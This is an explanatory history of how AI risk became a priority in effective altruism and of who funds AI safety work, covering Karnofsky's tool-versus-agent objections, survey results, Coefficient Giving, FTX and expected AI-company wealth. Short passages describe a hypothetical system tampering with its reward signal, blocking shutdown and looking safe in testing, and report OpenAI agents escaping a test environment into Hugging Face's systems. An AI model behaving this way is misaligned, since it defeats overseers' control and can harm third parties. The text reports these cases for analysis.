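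### The Oxford institute

The Future of Humanity Institute began with money from James Martin, an Oxford benefactor who thought this century would decide humanity's future. For the first few years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg recalls that they sometimes had to research less relevant subjects to pay the bills and fit in with the academics around them.

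AI became central partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence*. The Institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011, where an early manuscript circulated and Demis Hassabis, from the new company DeepMind, gave a talk. Over the next two years, the Institute hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey.

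By then the same people were involved in different organisations. Ord, who had founded Giving What We Can, was a researcher at Bostrom's institute. The institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and together they ran the Global Priorities Project, which studied how governments should set priorities and handle new technological risks. Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Dewey worked for Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, and was a research associate at MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead also moved from Oxford to Open Philanthropy, and shared a house with Karnofsky in San Francisco.

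Bostrom's institute grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic, with Open Philanthropy as its most important funder. Its relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy then broke down. Sandberg says it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In 2020 the faculty froze fundraising and hiring, and many researchers left. The faculty declined to renew the remaining contracts in late 2023, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg says his history of the institute is neither unbiased nor complete, and the faculty would presumably tell this part differently.

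### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky took AI risk seriously well before he supported any work on it. He wrote for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he also said the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

One problem was that nobody could tell whether the Institute's work would ever be useful. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that such tools were hard to value because nobody knew how soon they would be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

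A year later, Karnofsky set out his objections at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendliness" so that the first superintelligent system would have goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that it had succeeded and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent once someone switched the system on. After decades of learning to prove that codes are secure, cryptographers still make mistakes in the proofs or in the definition of security. He expected a theory that nobody could test by experiment to fare worse.

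He also thought there was a safer way to build such a system. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called software like this a *tool*. An *agent* makes the same calculation but then carries out the best action itself. Since nearly all existing software could run as a tool, he expected AGI could too. He accused the Institute of ignoring the distinction and encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

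His last main objection was that the theory would probably be irrelevant by the time anyone needed it. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the contrast between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. Some of the Institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

Karnofsky expected even a carefully designed AI agent to cause a catastrophe, but he objected to the Institute's remedy and doubted its competence. He complained that it had few impressive supporters or achievements, that its staff thought themselves unusually rational without much evidence, and that they spent most of their time on other things. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He still considered reducing extinction risks a promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their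 money into a fund and wait for a better option.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never clearly answered in writing. He added in the comments that when he took over and phoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

Other commenters criticised the idea of tool AI. One pointed out that if people follow a tool's complicated plan without understanding it, the plan could be as dangerous as an agent. A systems administrator said that automation naturally starts with a program that answers a question, and that once its answers are reliable, people let it act with as little human input as possible. AI companies later did much the same with chatbots, so this was a better forecast than Karnofsky's.

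### Why had the experts said nothing?

Karnofsky held back mainly because he assumed that a subject this important must have experts, and that if they didn't support the Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. His best guess at those counterarguments was the distinction between tools and agents.

He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly weren't interested in the risks, or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have definite reasons for dismissing the risks. He also kept talking to the Institute. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he questions Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about who was working on what.

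*Superintelligence*, published in 2014, had the biggest effect. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as the Institute, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, agreed that there was a *value alignment problem*, meaning that a powerful system might pursue goals that don't match what people want. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the AI researchers he came across used his argument about tools, which made him doubt that it had ever been the reason for their silence.

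In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AI researchers together with people worried about AI. Reports from the meeting convinced Karnofsky that the strong hidden counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. The open letter that followed was worded too broadly for him to take it as an endorsement of Bostrom's book. According to Open Philanthropy, Musk gave the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers.

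If AI researchers had not thought about the risk, their silence was no reason to dismiss it or to believe in it. Karnofsky's better evidence came from the technology. By 2015 the most exciting progress was in *deep learning*, where a large network learns from data, and *reinforcement learning*, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Reinforcement learning made it look easier to build an agent than a tool. Both methods also made it very hard to see how a system reached its decisions, but his idea of a safe tool depended on people being able to inspect its reasoning.

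In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky conceded that he had been wrong to wait for the experts, because no established field covered the subject. He had once seen AI risk as a strange preoccupation of the community, but now thought the community had been early to notice something important. In the longer account, he says that his new social circle also played a relatively minor part, though it is hard for people to judge such influences on themselves.

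He still rejected the argument that a tiny chance of saving the world is enough to justify a donation. He had learned that key staff at MIRI and Bostrom's institute mostly didn't rely on it either, and expected to show that the scenarios they feared had a probability of at least 1 or 10 per cent. He thought much of the movement still put too little weight on testing ideas against results, and that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones.

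### Unease at Google

By the summer of 2015 outsiders could see the change. That August, EA Global met at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, where Musk, Bostrom and Russell took part in a panel on AI risk. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist sympathetic to the movement, attended and wrote that he feared AI was pushing aside global poverty. He distrusted arguments that multiplied vast future populations by tiny probabilities. He also found it suspicious that a movement full of computer scientists had concluded that the best way to save the world was to do computer science.

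Karnofsky would have replied to the point about probabilities that he rejected such arguments too. The complaint about computer scientists is harder to answer, because people can have good reasons for a belief that is also convenient for them. Matthews had noticed a reason for suspicion but had not found a mistake.

### The case for making AI a priority

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. He introduced the term *transformative AI* for a system that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This let him discuss the consequences without first deciding whether a machine was generally intelligent.

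Karnofsky gave his reasons in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10 per cent or more. He expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but he thought a dictator or terrorist might misuse it, or a system might cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goal. He illustrated the second danger with a program that learns to play Atari games by maximising its score. A much more capable system with access to the real world might find that it could get the highest reward by tampering with its own reward signal and preventing anyone from switching it off. It might also look safe in testing, because it would not yet be capable enough, or know enough about the world, to try this.

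Karnofsky thought the stakes were high enough for the risk of a catastrophic accident to matter, even though he didn't think one was very likely. He also thought few people were working on the problem. Most of the organisations working on it had links to effective altruism, and their staff seldom had much experience of mainstream AI research.

He had long doubted that anyone could make useful progress so early, because transformative AI might be more than 100 years away and research on the systems of 2016 might have no bearing on it. He came to think this objection was weaker if the technology might arrive within 20 years, since the methods of 2016 could then still be in use. Researchers had also shown him technical problems they could start on at once, such as the one about tampering with rewards. Even if their solutions proved useless, the work would train people who could help later.

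This last reason makes the case hard to refute. If the early research fails to make AI safer, a funder can still say that the research built up the field, and it might take decades to find out whether the field was worth building. Karnofsky openly called the decision a bet and said that philanthropy was well suited to slow, uncertain work.

To check his thinking, Karnofsky's team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers they didn't already know well, deliberately including likely critics. They spoke to 25, about three-quarters of whom were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers who had opinions seemed broadly supportive. But most had given the subject little thought, and a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. The team therefore learned that most of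 the researchers didn't find the plan absurd, but they didn't test it against its best-informed opponents.

Karnofsky himself worried that his advisers and the movement formed an "echo chamber" that reinforced his views. He had also resolved to give more weight to arguments that thoughtful effective altruists took seriously. Doing so helps a funder notice a good idea early, but gives him less protection against a mistake that the whole group shares.

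### What members thought

The EA Survey has asked about causes since 2015. Rethink Priorities, which runs it, found that only the average ratings for AI risk and animal welfare rose steadily from their first inclusion in the survey to 2024. Moss and Schmiess found that the gap between highly engaged members and the rest extends to longtermist causes in general and to movement building.

The differences can be large. One wave of the survey compared respondents who gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, such as AI risk, with those who gave it only to a cause that helps people or animals in the near term:

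| Respondents | Only a longtermist cause | Only a near-term cause |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38% | 21% |
| Highly engaged | 47% | 13% |
| Less engaged | 26% | 31% |

According to a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, averages hide a split between highly engaged members and the rest. One group leans towards global poverty and the other towards AI risk, so the two causes can come out almost equal across a whole sample, as if the movement had no strong preference. The split matters because highly engaged members are more likely to work for the movement's organisations or run its groups.

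In its report on the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities warned against inferring too strong a relationship between involvement and causes, since its measures were imperfect and other influences might not appear in the data. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* says that even changes from year to year are uncertain, because there is no full list of effective altruists to compare the sample with and many people don't respond. A rise in AI risk's ratings could also come from new members who were already convinced of its importance when they joined.

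Members continued to care about causes other than AI. Even in 2024, after two years of public excitement about chatbots, 30 per cent of respondents called global health and poverty a top priority, compared with 35 per cent for AI, according to *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*.

### Why did it happen?

The main arguments for working on AI risk changed little in the years when they became popular, though members tend to say that they followed the better argument. Bostrom had already argued in 2003 for putting existential risk first, and Karnofsky thought *Superintelligence* largely repeated what Yudkowsky's institute had been saying. Bostrom stated the case more carefully, from Oxford, and respected people then took it seriously. Readers who had assumed that experts knew better learned something new about the experts from this, but not about the risk itself.

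Progress in AI explains more. It undermined Karnofsky's reason for thinking that AGI could be a harmless tool, and it made him expect transformative AI sooner. It probably also helps explain why support kept growing afterwards. It can't explain why Yudkowsky and Bostrom became worried, since both were writing about the danger long before deep learning began to advance quickly.

Donors' preferences mattered more for the size of the field than for its origin. Until 2016, about 60 per cent of the money at Bostrom's institute came from Oxford's Martin School, 20 per cent from an insurance company and 20 per cent from private donors. The institute had turned to AI well before Open Philanthropy made its first large grant there. But after 2016 the movement's largest funder was paying for research posts, fellowships and organisations, so a young member unsure which cause to choose could find a career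 in AI safety more easily than before. Open Philanthropy also deliberately gave great weight to the judgement of individual leaders, so Karnofsky's change of mind had consequences that another member's would not have had.

Recruitment is the hardest explanation to test. Many local groups are near leading universities and technology hubs, and computer science students may find AI risk a more plausible or interesting cause than malaria. 80,000 Hours reinforced any such tendency, and by the end of the 2010s it had AI at the top of its list of pressing problems. To separate its influence from the students' own leanings, one would need to know what they believed before they joined.

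The earliest technical recruits were mostly readers of LessWrong, rather than students whom the movement had persuaded. Many of the forum's readers had come across the case for AI risk before they took an interest in GiveWell. Karnofsky remembers little discussion of charity there before the middle of 2010. That year someone posted an article in favour of giving generously and effectively, and the forum ran a contest for the best essay on efficient charity.

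## Who pays for this work, and what did the collapse of FTX change?

Most of the money for the movement's work on AI comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who plan to give away nearly all of their Facebook fortune in their lifetimes. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna recalls that when they started, most people told them to follow their passions. This didn't help much because they had no fixed ideas about where to give. They partnered with GiveWell instead of hiring staff for their foundation, Good Ventures, and that partnership became Coefficient Giving.

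Coefficient's staff choose causes, look for grantees and investigate them, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. Tuna chairs Coefficient, so the main donor also helps to oversee the organisation that advises her. GiveWell has had its own board and finances since it separated from Coefficient, and it caps what Coefficient and Good Ventures contribute to its running costs at 20 per cent (GiveWell, 2017). The cap doesn't apply to grants to the charities GiveWell recommends, to which Coefficient has promised $1 billion for 2026.

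Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and said it wanted to work for many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It turned its programmes into funds open to other donors, and invited anyone wanting to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. Outside donors gave over $100 million through it in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025, but Good Ventures still supplied roughly four-fifths of the total. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the name change that most of the outside money had gone to global health, so the new donors have probably done little so far to reduce AI safety's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna.

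### How Coefficient chooses

Coefficient compares causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, the framework that 80,000 Hours turned into a formula. It had good data on all three for lead poisoning. Lead causes around a million deaths a year, about as many as malaria, yet philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it. There was also evidence of progress in Bangladesh. After a 2019 study found lead in turmeric and the food regulator acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 per cent. Coefficient brought together twelve partners, who committed over $125 million.

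In global health, Coefficient also sets a bar that every grant must meet. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) puts it at 1,000x, meaning each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health programme meets the bar if it saves a year of healthy life for $100. Until July 2026 the bar was about 2,000x, or $50 per healthy year. Coefficient lowered it because it had much more to spend and the best opportunities can absorb only so much before returns fall, as they would for donors to Problem B.

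GiveWell sets its own funding bar, measured in its own units. Coefficient tries to keep the two bars roughly level, because if one organisation were rejecting better grants than the other was making, moving money between them would do more good at no extra cost.

There is no such figure for AI. Coefficient says formal cost-effectiveness estimates are less informative when the goal is to reduce the chance of catastrophe. Its staff set intermediate goals, then compare and rank proposals. This may be the best anyone can do, but it leaves the split between AI and malaria to the judgement of a few people. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the ideal as a budget in which an extra dollar would do the same good in any fund, and says Coefficient applies this within causes and only sometimes across them.

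A post by Coefficient grantmakers, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes where AI grants come from. Some groups apply, often through a published call for proposals, and Coefficient's grant investigator may reshape their plans. Others are past grantees whom Coefficient encourages to grow. Staff also look for work that nobody is doing and help create an organisation to do it. According to the post, when Coefficient fails to fill a grantmaking job, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. Some of the people it wants to hire could earn millions a year at an AI company, doing safety work that they consider about as useful.

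Coefficient has responded by approving grants faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, to fund an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

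Quick decisions suit a funder who thinks powerful AI may arrive within a few years, but they give fewer people a chance to notice a mistake. Outsiders can't easily catch these mistakes either. A commenter in the forum thread *Eric Dalva’s quick takes* says Open Philanthropy used to list its grants publicly, whereas Coefficient now features only selected ones.

### How much goes to AI?

The table gives Coefficient's figures. The 2024 total and the percentages are rough calculations from its statements, including its statement that its giving grew by over 50 per cent in 2025.

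| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| All causes | about $650 million | over $1 billion | over $2 billion |
| AI as a share of the total | about 25% | about 33% | just under 50% |

In March 2026 Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. But in August alone Coefficient committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

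The 2026 total in the table is a minimum. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion. AI and GiveWell's recommendations alone would account for that much, before counting biosecurity, farmed animals, housing or scientific research. The AI figures may also be low, since Coefficient's description of them doesn't mention its policy grants.

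For the movement as a whole, Moore's estimates for 2025 support Robinson's claim to AFP that global health gets much more money than AI, but the share going to global catastrophic risks had risen from about 20 per cent to about 30 per cent in a year. Excluding Coefficient's funding, about 70 per cent of the money in 2025 went to global health and about 10 per cent to global catastrophic risks.

Within Coefficient, funding for global health and AI had already become about equal. Moore's 35 per cent share for global health is about $350 million, almost exactly what Coefficient committed to AI. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million for people and farmed animals combined, which is consistent with this.

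In 2026 both causes will receive over $1 billion. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, $212 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It also launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries cope with cuts in foreign aid. GiveWell expects its grants to approach or pass $1 billion, up from $418 million in 2025 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Much of that money comes from Coefficient, so adding the two organisations' totals would count it twice.

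Global health probably still gets more than AI, but the claim that it gets "much more" is hard to defend for 2026. The gap may also close, because Coefficient calls its extra money for GiveWell a "one-off surge" and plans to keep expanding its AI work as long as it finds good grants. Dalva, who is part of the movement, thinks the surge money would do far more good over ten years in other areas, such as AI or biosecurity.

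### The smaller funders

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had backed Yudkowsky's institute, is the best-known alternative source of funding. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recently distributed tens of millions of dollars a year. Each member of a panel estimates how much good each applicant would do with each additional amount of money, and software combines the estimates into a set of grants. An applicant can therefore succeed even if only one or two panel members are enthusiastic.

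The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants, often to individual researchers. It belongs to EA Funds, a group of donation funds that the Centre for Effective Altruism took over in July 2025. The Centre (2026) says the fund is in "maintenance mode" until it can hire a full-time head, and will probably relaunch after that with a new name and a different scope. The Animal Welfare Fund, which already has a full-time head, raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined.

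Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and makes grants on their behalf. It is only partly an alternative to Coefficient, which helped pay Longview's early running costs. Coefficient is also the largest funder of the groups that persuade other people to give. Moore counts about a dozen organisations that moved more than $10 million in 2025 and only one that moved more than $1 billion. An AI safety group that Coefficient turns down can apply elsewhere, but the other funders would struggle to replace Coefficient if it left the field.

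### FTX and the Future Fund

For most of 2022, the movement seemed to have a second donor on Moskovitz's scale, Sam Bankman-Fried. He was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when MacAskill told him about earning to give. He became a trader at Jane Street and gave away about half his salary. In 2017 he worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism and started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Many of its first employees came from the movement, and Tallinn lent it money.

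In early 2018 about half of Alameda's staff left after a dispute over how Bankman-Fried ran the company. Time magazine reported in 2023 that some of them had warned leading effective altruists that he was reckless and untrustworthy. FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, opened only in 2019, so their warnings can't have been about the fraud there. But they gave the movement's leaders reason to be careful about accepting his money and presenting him as a model.

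His foundation opened the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. Nick Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it, and MacAskill advised it. The fund said it would give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. It also gave many people their own budgets to hand out as they saw fit, which helped it move much faster than Open Philanthropy. By the end of June it had made grants and investments of about $130 million.

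The money came from a business that was using its customers' deposits. FTX let Alameda borrow them, and Alameda spent them on loans, investments and other things. In early November 2022, a news report on Alameda's finances alarmed customers, who rushed to withdraw their money. FTX was about $8 billion short. It stopped paying out withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy three days later.

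The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, saying they probably couldn't pay many of the grants they had promised. Some recipients had already hired people or left other jobs because of those promises. Open Philanthropy invited recipients to apply to it instead, but it could not take over the whole programme and was reviewing its own spending.

Groups that had already received FTX money risked having to return it, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover gifts it made before it failed. Many recipients also felt that the money belonged to FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety, said it would return a grant of $1.25 million. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March.

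The collapse left the movement dependent on a single large donor again, but with a worse reputation. Robinson's strategy for the Centre for Effective Altruism is to reduce the risk of "overdependence on a single funder" by raising more from other people, and to repair the movement's reputation. The repair has been slow. The Centre wanted seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three, partly because the movement's damaged reputation put some candidates off. One applicant said she had been reluctant to take any job that would put effective altruism on her CV.

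Ordinary donors may have regained some standing. A volunteer organiser who commented on the Centre's strategy remembered years when members treated giving money as second-rate and outdated. If a billionaire seems ready to pay for everything, another £3,000 a year hardly matters. The organiser thought members who donate also help local groups, because donors are used to judging other people's projects rather than pitching their own.

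### The break-up of Effective Ventures

The umbrella charity that the Oxford groups created in 2011 later took the name Effective Ventures. It was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that employed staff and held money for projects that otherwise operated independently, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and EA Funds. This arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, saves a new group from registering a charity and finding its own lawyers and accountants.

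The collapse of FTX exposed a weakness in Effective Ventures' structure. Its projects had separate names and managers but shared a legal entity, so a claim over money that one project had received was a claim against the charity that housed them all. MacAskill and Beckstead were also trustees of the British charity while working with the Future Fund, so they had to stand aside from decisions about FTX just when the charity needed to make them. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that its two charities would pay the bankrupt company about $26.8 million, the amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It also said that it would spin off its projects as independent organisations.

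Giving What We Can left Effective Ventures in 2024, and by the start of 2026 only the Centre for Effective Altruism remained, with EA Funds inside it. The Centre had missed its original date for leaving and was aiming for early to mid-2026. When a reader asked why it would leave if it was the only project left, the Centre replied that the structure was needlessly complicated for one organisation, since Effective Ventures needs a chief executive in each country and an independent Centre would need only one.

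Now that the projects are independent, each has to pay for its own administration. The Centre's operations team grew from 5 people to 16 in 2025, partly through transfers from Effective Ventures. But a scandal involving one project's donor should no longer put the other projects' money at risk. Independence won't protect them from problems with a donor they share, and most of them still rely heavily on Coefficient.

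### The expected money from Anthropic and OpenAI

The next large fortunes are likely to come from AI companies. In her May 2026 essay *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated how much they would add to charity. She counted the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, then worth about $220 billion, and the money she expected from Anthropic, whose seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth and whose employees get generous matching when they donate.

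TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Ransohoff's total was roughly $370 billion, which leaves about $150 billion for Anthropic's founders and staff. She assumed that the donors would spend 10 per cent of the total each year, or $37 billion. In September Berger gave Smith an estimate of about $40 billion a year, which is the same calculation rounded up. That would be as much as four or five Gates Foundations spend, but less than a tenth of American charitable giving.

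Both numbers in the calculation could be badly wrong, and the table shows some alternatives. American private foundations must by law pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets a year. Ransohoff says the annual total could approach $100 billion if valuations double and donors spend faster.

| Money set aside for charity | Share spent each year | Yearly giving |
|---|---|---|
| $370 billion | 1.5% | $5.6 billion |
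| $370 billion | 5% | $18.5 billion |
| $370 billion | 10% | $37 billion |
| $740 billion | 13.5% | $100 billion |

The lowest rate comes from Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He said that in earlier waves of new wealth, even the rich gave away only about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. That may be a share of everything they owned, so it may not be directly comparable with Ransohoff's 10 per cent of money already meant for charity. Reich also said that wealth advisers encourage new millionaires to use donor-advised funds, which can delay the money reaching charities. These accounts give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. Berger replied that they pay out around 20 per cent a year on average. Reich accepted that industry reports give similar figures, but said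 that some accounts pay out nothing for decades despite that average.

The OpenAI Foundation also seems likely to start slowly. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, which is less than half of 1 per cent of the $220 billion. Its stake in a private company is hard to sell, so this plan is weak evidence of how much it will spend later.

Reich also saw a reason for faster giving. People who expect AI to make the world extremely rich within ten or twenty years should give now, because on their view charity will matter less afterwards. The philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global is among the sceptics of the whole idea. Its *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott, and predicts a smaller transformation this time than enthusiasts do.

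Anthropic has since gone public, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares promised but not yet issued. The first trade was at $111.50. OpenAI's listing was still a plan when Smith wrote in September.

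The founders can't immediately sell shares to fund their pledges. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that they and other large shareholders may have to wait up to a year before selling, and most other existing holders up to 180 days. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares from the first day. Much of the money will therefore arrive in 2027 at the earliest, and the amount will depend on the share price at the time.

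Some of the new money won't go to AI safety. *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that donors connected with the AI industry had already given about $40 million that year to help farmed animals. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of existing organisations like his. The OpenAI Foundation has its own staff and priorities, and Anthropic's donors are, in his words, just a "bunch of individuals".

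Coefficient is nevertheless spending more now, partly because it expects this money. It wants grantees to hire and plan early so that they can use larger sums well when they come. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient says that its forecast for global health multiplies three very uncertain numbers: what the assets will be worth, how much the owners will soon give away, and how much of that will go to global health. It thinks the sum is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

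The Future Fund's grantees also planned around a fortune held in a volatile asset. The comparison is limited, because Coefficient is spending money that Good Ventures already has, and a grantee with a signed grant isn't relying on Anthropic's share price. The danger comes later, if an organisation has tripled its staff and the new donors it expected to keep paying them don't appear.

### Can AI wealth pay for independent scrutiny?

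In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood had received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and Coefficient's grantmakers later recommended more than $70 million for Redwood's next two years.

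TNW argues that as AI fortunes replace older ones, independent scrutiny of the leading companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If AI shares fall, so does the budget for checking AI companies, and TNW thinks this would happen just when the checking matters most. That would be true if shares crashed because an AI system had caused a disaster, but if investors lost faith because progress had stalled, there might be less to fear from AI and less need for auditors.

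Long grants offer some protection against falls in the stock market, which don't affect money an organisation has already received. Redwood's new funding covers two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has a $68 million renewal over three.

A donor's interests could also affect what researchers find, or at least what they look for. A donor whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares loses money if a grantee shows that Anthropic's models are dangerous, and may gain if the grantee embarrasses OpenAI. This can matter even if the donor never gives an instruction, because researchers know who pays them and can choose a project less awkward for the donor without writing anything false.

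Berger defends the arrangement mainly by pointing to the alternatives. He told Smith that governments move slowly and that their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. He said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He says that groups like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. He also rejects the description of Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation" and says the organisation has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than others do.

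Berger is probably right that philanthropy had to pay for this work first. The Hugging Face investigation is also weak evidence of dependence on AI wealth, since most of the money for Coefficient's grants came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, although he was also an early investor in Anthropic. But Berger's argument is a reason for somebody other than the companies and governments to pay, not evidence that people who own large amounts of AI stock can do so without affecting the results.

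In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a rule to remove one conflict of interest. When it invests in AI or biosecurity companies for charitable reasons, any shares it receives will go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it will have no financial reason to want those companies to do well. The rule doesn't affect its donors' own holdings.

Having more funders would help if their interests differed. Coefficient says it wants global health to depend less on any one funder, including itself, because having several makes a field sturdier and less prone to groupthink. The same reasoning applies to AI safety but is harder to act on there, because new donors who all worked at Anthropic are exposed to the same share price, even if their opinions differ.

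Reich's criticism applies to wealthy donors in general. He told Asterisk's audience that large-scale philanthropy turns private money into public influence, so it deserves scrutiny as well as gratitude. He thinks philanthropy works best when donors test an idea, gather evidence and then ask the public to adopt it. Berger sees large gifts much as he sees small ones, as attempts to improve the world according to the giver's values. He considers philanthropy especially useful for those whom voters and markets neglect, such as farmed animals and people who need a malaria vaccine but can't vote in American elections.

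Berger and Reich are closer on AI than this suggests. Berger told Smith that experts trained with philanthropic money could later work for regulators, which would be the handover Reich wants. A regulator could also insist on access. The investigators got access to OpenAI in July because the company invited them, and no donor could have forced it to let them in.

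## Which AI risk organisations came out of the movement, and by what routes?

METR and Redwood Research, the two groups that investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, were both founded after 2020, as were most groups in the field. The forum post *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists about 70 groups that do technical research on AI safety, nearly two-thirds of which started in 2022 or later.

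Some of these groups are *spin-outs*, which began as a team, project or student initiative inside another organisation in the movement's network and then became independent. Others are *linked organisations*, which share funders, staff or ideas with the movement but began elsewhere. A grant from Coefficient Giving doesn't by itself make a group part of the movement, because Coefficient also funds ordinary university researchers.

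### A university loses a team

The political scientist Allan Dafoe started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016. A year later he joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to set up an AI governance programme. Sandberg recalls that the institute's staff had come to think a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy AI safely was a separate problem. Dafoe's programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 and grew into the institute's largest team.

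In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. Oxford told GovAI that he couldn't hold both posts, and that its status as an Oxford research centre depended on his position there. GovAI's staff had already considered setting up a non-profit, which would involve much less administration, and most of the people they worked with were by then based elsewhere, so they decided to leave. Sandberg says the team left to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy. Both accounts can be true, since the job explains why GovAI left that year and the restrictions probably explain why nobody tried very hard to stay.

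Sandberg reports that those restrictions left a large part of one grant unspent. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the faculty's history, but the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and later stopped making them. A funder in that position can achieve more by paying the same researchers somewhere else.
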